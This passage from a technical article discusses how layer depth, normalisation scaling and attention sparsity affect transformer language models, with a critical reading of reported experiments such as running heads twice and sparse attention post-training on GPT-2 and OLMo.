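The researchers then trained 32-layer models with the same number of parameters as a 16-layer one. Without changes, only 17 of the 32 layers (53%) were useful. Training on 4,096-token sequences increased this to 59%, and stronger weight decay to 63%. Adding shared keys and values and selective feed-forward networks brought it to 75%, or 24 layers. Average accuracy on two benchmarks reached 44.1%, over four percentage points higher than the 16-layer model's. The longer sequences, the step most closely related to attention sparsity, accounted for about two of the seven additional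 useful layers.

#### Normalisation scaling

Sun, Song and colleagues, who described the curse of depth, proposed a more direct remedy. They multiply the normalised input to each block in layer $l$ by a fixed factor:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)}{\sqrt{l}}$$

The factor is 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.2 at layer 25. This reportedly improves pretraining and lets deeper layers contribute more.

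Slower growth alone doesn't explain that benefit. Suppose each layer adds one vector to the residual stream, in an independent direction and with a length proportional to the layer's input. Without scaling, every added vector has length 1, and the stream's length reaches about 5.7 after 32 layers. With scaling, the stream's length reaches only about 2.0, but the last added vector has length 0.18, which is 9% of the stream's length, compared with 18% without scaling. Any improvement must therefore come from how the weights adapt during training or from responses that this simple model leaves out.

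In a layer without biases or query-key normalisation, the scaling also divides queries and keys by $\sqrt{l}$ each, and therefore attention scores by $l$. At layer 25, a score difference of 5 between two tokens becomes 0.2, and the higher-scoring token's attention weight falls from 0.993 to 0.55. Training can restore the original difference by enlarging the query and key matrices or the learned gains. A trained model with this scaling could therefore have larger query and key weights in deep layers without having more concentrated attention.

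The evidence that limiting variance makes layers useful is mixed. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* reports one test in which a different weight initialization cut the final variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, but the share of useful layers stayed at 0.81 and the loss barely changed (2.70 against 2.71). The variance reduction was fairly small, so larger ones may still help.

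### How layers develop during training

Some of the most direct layer-by-layer evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a 16-layer Llama-style model with about 570 million parameters and 16 heads per layer on 20 billion tokens. They recorded the entropy of every head throughout training. Entropy generally declined, but the heads in a layer did not all change together. The variance between heads' entropies surged early and then fell in deep layers, while it rose steadily in shallow layers.

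The researchers interpret this variance as a measure of specialisation and conclude that deep layers mature first. But the variance could also surge and then fall without specialisation if the heads became concentrated at different times, perhaps by attending to a sink. Suppose all the heads in a layer start with a normalised entropy of 0.95 and end at 0.15. The variance is zero at the beginning and end, but reaches 0.16 when half of the heads have changed. Plotting the weight each head gives the sink during training would help distinguish these explanations.

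The researchers used the observed order to design a training method that adds computation to the deepest selected layers first. The method averaged 43.49% on four benchmarks, compared with 42.75% when it started with the shallowest of them and 42.10% for the ordinary model. Starting with the shallowest layers also caused sudden jumps in attention entropy. These results support adding computation from deep to shallow, but they don't show that the heads in deep layers had specialised.

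#### Running heads twice

Chen and colleagues also tested individual layers by training models in which some heads ran twice. After the attention block wrote to the stream, these heads read the updated stream and wrote to it again before the feed-forward block ran. The table shows how much this lowered perplexity from the ordinary model's 23.973.

| Layer | Two broadest heads | Two narrowest heads | All heads | Whole layer |
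|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.413 |
| 8 | 0.486 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.137 |
| 16 | 0.470 | 0.176 | 0.262 | 0.262 |

Running the two broadest heads again worked best in all three layers, even though it took much less computation than repeating the whole layer. In layers 2 and 8, running the narrowest heads again did almost as well, and the paper reports no repeat experiments to show whether such small differences are reliable. The choice made a clear difference only in layer 16, the last.

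This experiment separates the effects of entropy and depth better than the masking test on Qwen3-0.6B because it compares broad and narrow heads within the same layer. The results suggest that the importance of broad attention varies with depth. However, the experiment measures the benefit of running the heads again, so it doesn't show how much the original heads matter.

#### Growth in attention and feed-forward outputs

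*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* tracked the variance of each block's output in 16-layer and 32-layer models. The variance of feed-forward outputs grew faster with depth than that of attention outputs, much as it did in the later part of GPT-2 XL. Both grew only moderately compared with the variance of the residual stream, which accumulates all of these outputs.

Kurtosis, a statistic sensitive to outliers, was higher in the early layers than in the deep ones, so a few oversized coordinates don't seem to explain why the variance keeps growing. This also fits with massive activations, which appear early and persist, being separate from the gradual growth of the stream as a whole.

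### Training attention to be sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took finished models and trained them further to use as few attention connections as possible. Softmax can make a weight tiny but never exactly zero, so they added a switch $G_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

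The switch is either 0 or 1. If the dot product is −6, the switch is open about 0.25% of the time. Training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure towards sparsity increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above.

| Model | Text length (tokens) | Loss before | Loss after | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
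| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The method raises perplexity by about 2% in GPT-2 and 5% in OLMo, although the researchers say it retains the original loss. The sparse OLMo model performed similarly to the original on several benchmarks.

A 64-token text has 2,080 possible connections from a token to itself or an earlier one. If the percentage refers to these, the average GPT-2 head keeps between four and five, so at least 59 tokens receive nothing through it. Because the remaining weights aren't scaled back up to sum to 1, a head can output nothing without a sink, as in gated attention. Draye and colleagues don't report what happened to the sinks.

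The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. On a task of copying a letter sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2 model's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the main tests, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Under an alternative ranking of heads, averaged over many examples, the sparse GPT-2 model needed more heads than the original on only one task, which was choosing a number larger than one mentioned earlier.

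Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to predict almost as well with far fewer connections, but not that the original model could have done without them. GPT-2's weights had ample opportunity to reorganise during 1.2 million further training steps. The short texts may also have made the task easier, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully explored tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

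The reported percentages are averages over heads, so they don't show which layers lost the most connections. The penalty is the same for a connection in layer 1 as for one in layer 12, so training could distribute the remaining connections very unevenly. An average of 0.22% in GPT-2's 12 layers could mean that every layer keeps 0.22%, or that two layers keep 1.32% and the other ten keep none.

Two examples show where connections remained. In a four-layer model trained from the start to add two-digit numbers, each digit of the answer attended in layer 1 to the digits it had to add. In layer 2, it attended to the information needed for carrying, but only when there was something to carry. The second example is GPT-2 completing "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse version, five connections in late layers carried 80% of the direct influence from the features for "large" to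 the answer. In the original, it took more than 40 heads to account for the same share.
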